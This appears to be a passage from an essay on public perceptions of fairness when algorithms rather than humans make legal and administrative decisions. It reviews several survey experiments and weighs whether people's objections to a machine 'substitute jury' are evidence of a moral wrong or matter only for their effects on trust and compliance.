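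| Average fairness, 1 to 7 | Human alone | Algorithm advises, human always analyses the case too | Algorithm usually decides, human sometimes analyses the case | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

The gap between the human alone and the algorithm alone was 0.25 points, less than half the gap Chen and colleagues found in their larger study. Doubts about accuracy don't seem to explain it. Participants expected the two to be about equally accurate (averages of 4.90 and 4.83 on another seven-point scale), and adjusting for these expectations hardly changed the gap. Although the stories don't describe outcomes, this is better evidence of a procedural objection than the John Smith studies provide.

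But participants also read that the human had discretion, whereas nobody could override the algorithm. They may have worried that the algorithm would give an absurd order, such as to search everyone at a funeral, which any sensible officer would have stopped. A rating of the algorithm's general accuracy might not capture that worry.

People also seemed fairly relaxed about decisions that no human adopts. When the algorithm usually decided and a human only sometimes analysed the case, most decisions were of this kind, yet participants rated the arrangement about as fair as leaving everything to a human, except in school admissions. They may care more that a human could step in than that one adopts each decision. They most liked having a human always analyse the case as well, largely because they expected this to be the most accurate arrangement, though in practice reviewers often make an accurate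 system worse.

### Reasons, grounds and appeals

Henning and Langenbach (2024) ran a German experiment with 4,250 people, reported in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. They kept the outcome of each story fixed and varied who made the decision and the reasons given for it. In the stories, an asylum seeker wants to move closer to his sister, a mother wants a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate applies for a master's programme. Some participants saw only the outcome. Others also saw an assurance that the decision followed the applicable regulations, or a list of general criteria. The fullest versions applied the criteria to the person, explaining either what led to the result or what would have changed it.

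Participants again rated automated decisions as less fair overall. Giving reasons about the particular person raised ratings for both humans and machines, but it raised them more for machines, and in some cases effectively closed the gap. In the John Smith studies, by contrast, making the decision understandable raised both ratings about equally. This may be because John received no reasons. He could have worked out from the flowchart how it applied to him, whereas the German applicants learned why they got their results.

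This result is more favourable to the substitute jury. Where giving individual reasons for both decisions closes the gap, people should prefer a machine's decision with reasons to a human decision without them, such as a jury's verdict. The John Smith figures point the other way. Neither study included a verdict of guilt, so it is unclear which is the better guide.

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, tested what makes people see a decision as legitimate. By "legitimate" they meant proper or appropriate by society's norms, not that the decision-maker was entitled to decide. They ran nine surveys of 384 to 538 people about companies' decisions, such as whom to hire and which insurance claims to pay. Participants used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate. The outcomes varied. The analysis compares algorithmic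 decisions with one another, so it can't show whether people would rather have a human decide.

The grounds of a decision strongly affected how legitimate people thought it was. Decisions that favoured the person affected averaged 33 and unfavourable ones −4. When the story added that race had partly determined the decision, even favourable decisions averaged −34. People thought it less legitimate to give someone a job partly because of race than to turn someone down with no such ground in the story. Using the day of the week as a ground also lowered ratings, by 35 points in the survey that tested this without stating outcomes. That resembles the complaint against the coin-tossing judge, because the day has nothing to do with the applicant.

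However, a favourable decision isn't always correct, and the grocery store may have hired the wrong person. Participants may also have thought that a company that hires by race or weekday will treat other applicants badly, which is how an instrumentalist would explain their reaction.

In the survey that varied outcomes and safeguards together, the right to appeal to a review board raised ratings by about 8 points, compared with only telling people that a computer had decided. Hiring a professional to oversee the system made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that people want someone who can change the decision in their own case, and aren't reassured by a supervisor who may never look at their case.

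### When people prefer the algorithm

Researchers don't always find a preference for humans, and some of their disagreement may come from asking different questions. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies, 23 of them conducted in the United States. Some computer scientists used "procedural fairness" to mean the choice of information that goes into a system. Social scientists usually meant something broader, including whether decisions are consistent and whether anyone can reverse them. A person could think an algorithm fair in one sense and unfair in the other.

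Other disagreements seem to reflect the setting. In studies that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe, university students rated admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. In another study, people generally rated humans and algorithms about equally but preferred the algorithm when the consequences were severe, as when a prosecutor decides whether to bring criminal charges. Public employees thought algorithms were fairer for simple tasks and humans were fairer for complex ones that are hard to express in numbers.

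The kind of task is a plausible explanation. If so, people might accept a machine's finding about who climbed through a window but want a human to decide whether a frightened man acted reasonably. The John Smith studies offer only weak support. The gap was 0.35 points for the camera, where the dispute was about a smudge, and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, which required moral judgment. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to detect a difference much below half a point, so it can't rule out a real difference that small.

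High stakes could make people want a human who might show mercy, or a machine that won't act on a grudge. The findings on prosecution suggest the latter, while the John Smith studies found no clear effect. In those stories the stakes rose along with the need for moral judgment, so if the two have opposite effects on what people prefer, those effects may have partly cancelled out.

The explanation that people expect human bias has better support. In one study of traffic enforcement, black participants preferred a red-light camera to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few black people served in the local force. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results, the human and the algorithm scored about the same only in policing. This was because the police officer scored 0.5 to 0.6 points lower than the human decision-makers in the other settings, while the policing algorithm scored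 only 0.2 points lower than the other algorithms.

The John Smith stories describe experienced judges and never mention prejudice. A black defendant who knows how juries drawn from all-white pools have treated people like him may be comparing the machine with a jury he trusts less than he would those judges.

### Whether an objection is evidence of a wrong

Philosophers often treat people's considered reactions to a case as evidence about what is right. The coin-tossing judge is a useful example mainly because so many people think that even the guilty man has a complaint. Someone could use the experiments in the same way:

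1. If many people judge a procedure unfair after considering it carefully, that is some reason to think it is unfair.
2. Many people judge machine decisions less fair than human decisions with the same outcome.
3. The best explanation is that they notice something morally important that the machine lacks.
4. So there is some reason to think that machine decisions wrong people even when the outcome is right.

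People can rate one procedure as less fair than another without considering it unfair. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant considered it somewhat fair. The averages also don't show how widely the objection is shared. A gap of half a point could mean that everyone objects slightly, or that one person in six lowers the rating by three points and the rest don't object. Someone who believes in a right to a human decision would find the second result much more encouraging.

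Still, the size of the gap is no reason to dismiss it. In the larger John Smith study, replacing the judge with an algorithm lowered ratings by 0.58 points, twice the 0.29-point drop from denying John a hearing. Most people think courts owe defendants a hearing. If the smaller drop can reflect a claim that serious, the larger one might too.

The third premise is the weakest. Susienka describes a judge who grasps what the decision means for John's life. If participants were noticing this, their beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective should explain much of the gap, but those beliefs explained only 12% of it. Participants could be reacting to something the questions didn't cover, such as whether anyone is accountable for the decision, though the studies don't show that they were.

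People may also sincerely defend a procedure because they like what it produces. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) describes an experiment in which participants earned money through tedious work and then owed a 30% tax, which went to one of ten organizations. They could pay to have the organization chosen by a vote instead of at random. They paid more when their vote had more influence, as though they valued having a say. But most of them also believed, correctly, that other people would vote for organizations they themselves found acceptable. Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants mainly wanted the money to go where they preferred. The experiment involved no algorithm, and someone can want both a say and a good result, but it shows how easily researchers could mistake one wish for the other.

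Popular reactions can also be badly wrong. In Mississippi in 1955, many white people would probably have rated an all-white jury as fairer than a mixed one, but that would have been no reason to favour all-white juries. We therefore need to know why people object to algorithmic decisions before treating their objections as evidence, even though disliking a machine is different from despising a group of people.

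### Doubt and unfamiliarity

Perhaps participants objected because they had never encountered a robot judge and didn't believe what they read about it. This explains the John Smith results fairly well, since people doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though it was described as accurate in the story. Their doubt was reasonable, because anyone can write that an algorithm is highly accurate, and in real life the claim often comes from the company selling it.

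This explanation fits Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results less well, because their participants expected equal accuracy and still preferred the human. A defender of the explanation has to say that participants still objected because nobody could overrule the algorithm. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by using a second algorithm to decide appeals. If people then rated the two-stage system as highly as a human judge, that would mean they had wanted a way to correct mistakes. If they still preferred the human, the procedural objection would look stronger.

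A better experiment would also remove the doubt about each case. Every version of the story could reveal that the woman committed the burglary and that the court convicted her, for the same reasons and with the same right of appeal. Only the source of the verdict would differ, and it would be a jury, a panel of experts or a machine. None of these four experiments includes a jury, so they can't show whether people who reject the machine would miss human judgment in general or the judgment of ordinary citizens.

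Unfamiliarity is harder to assess. Chen and colleagues collected their answers in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a language model. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe such findings as snapshots of changing attitudes. Henning and Langenbach still found a gap in their 2024 paper, but they asked different questions in a different country, so we can learn little about the trend by comparing their results with those of the earlier studies.

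If the gap disappeared as people got used to machines, they might have learned that their objection was baseless, or they might have stopped noticing something bad. People get used to long waits for trial, but that doesn't make the waits fair. It would help to ask people a machine had judged, including some it had wrongly convicted.

### Reactions that matter for their effects

An instrumentalist can treat public dislike of the substitute jury as a bad consequence like any other, without deciding whether the objections are correct. People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, and they may be less willing to report crimes or testify if they distrust the courts.

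Distrust could greatly reduce the machine's benefits. Suppose it makes witnesses less willing to help, so that 5% of the guilty people the machine would have convicted never reach court. The machine would then convict 722 guilty people instead of 760, about as many as juries do, and its only remaining advantage would be that it convicts 30 fewer innocent people.

These experiments don't establish whether the effect would be close to that size. The four studies of algorithms measured opinions, not whether anyone obeyed a decision. Chen and colleagues rely on earlier research to connect perceived fairness with compliance. The tax experiment offers some direct evidence, since participants with more influence over where the money went paid their taxes more honestly, but a small tax in a laboratory is very different from a criminal trial.

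The public could also easily come to trust a more accurate court less than one with a human jury. Engel points out that openness can damage trust by making occasional mistakes widely known. If engineers test the substitute jury and publish every error they find, the public will read about innocent people it convicted, while the mistakes of human juries mostly stay hidden.

If reactions mattered only for their effects, it would also make no difference whether a court earned them. Chen and colleagues warn that someone could design long hearings that never change a machine's decision, or false explanations that soothe people. The woman with the fingerprints could speak for an hour into a disconnected microphone, go to prison believing that the court had listened, and rate the procedure 6 out of 7. An instrumentalist can object that people usually discover such tricks and then trust the courts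 less. But she seems to have a complaint even if no one discovers the trick. The court owed her a real hearing, and her high rating doesn't make up for the lack of one.
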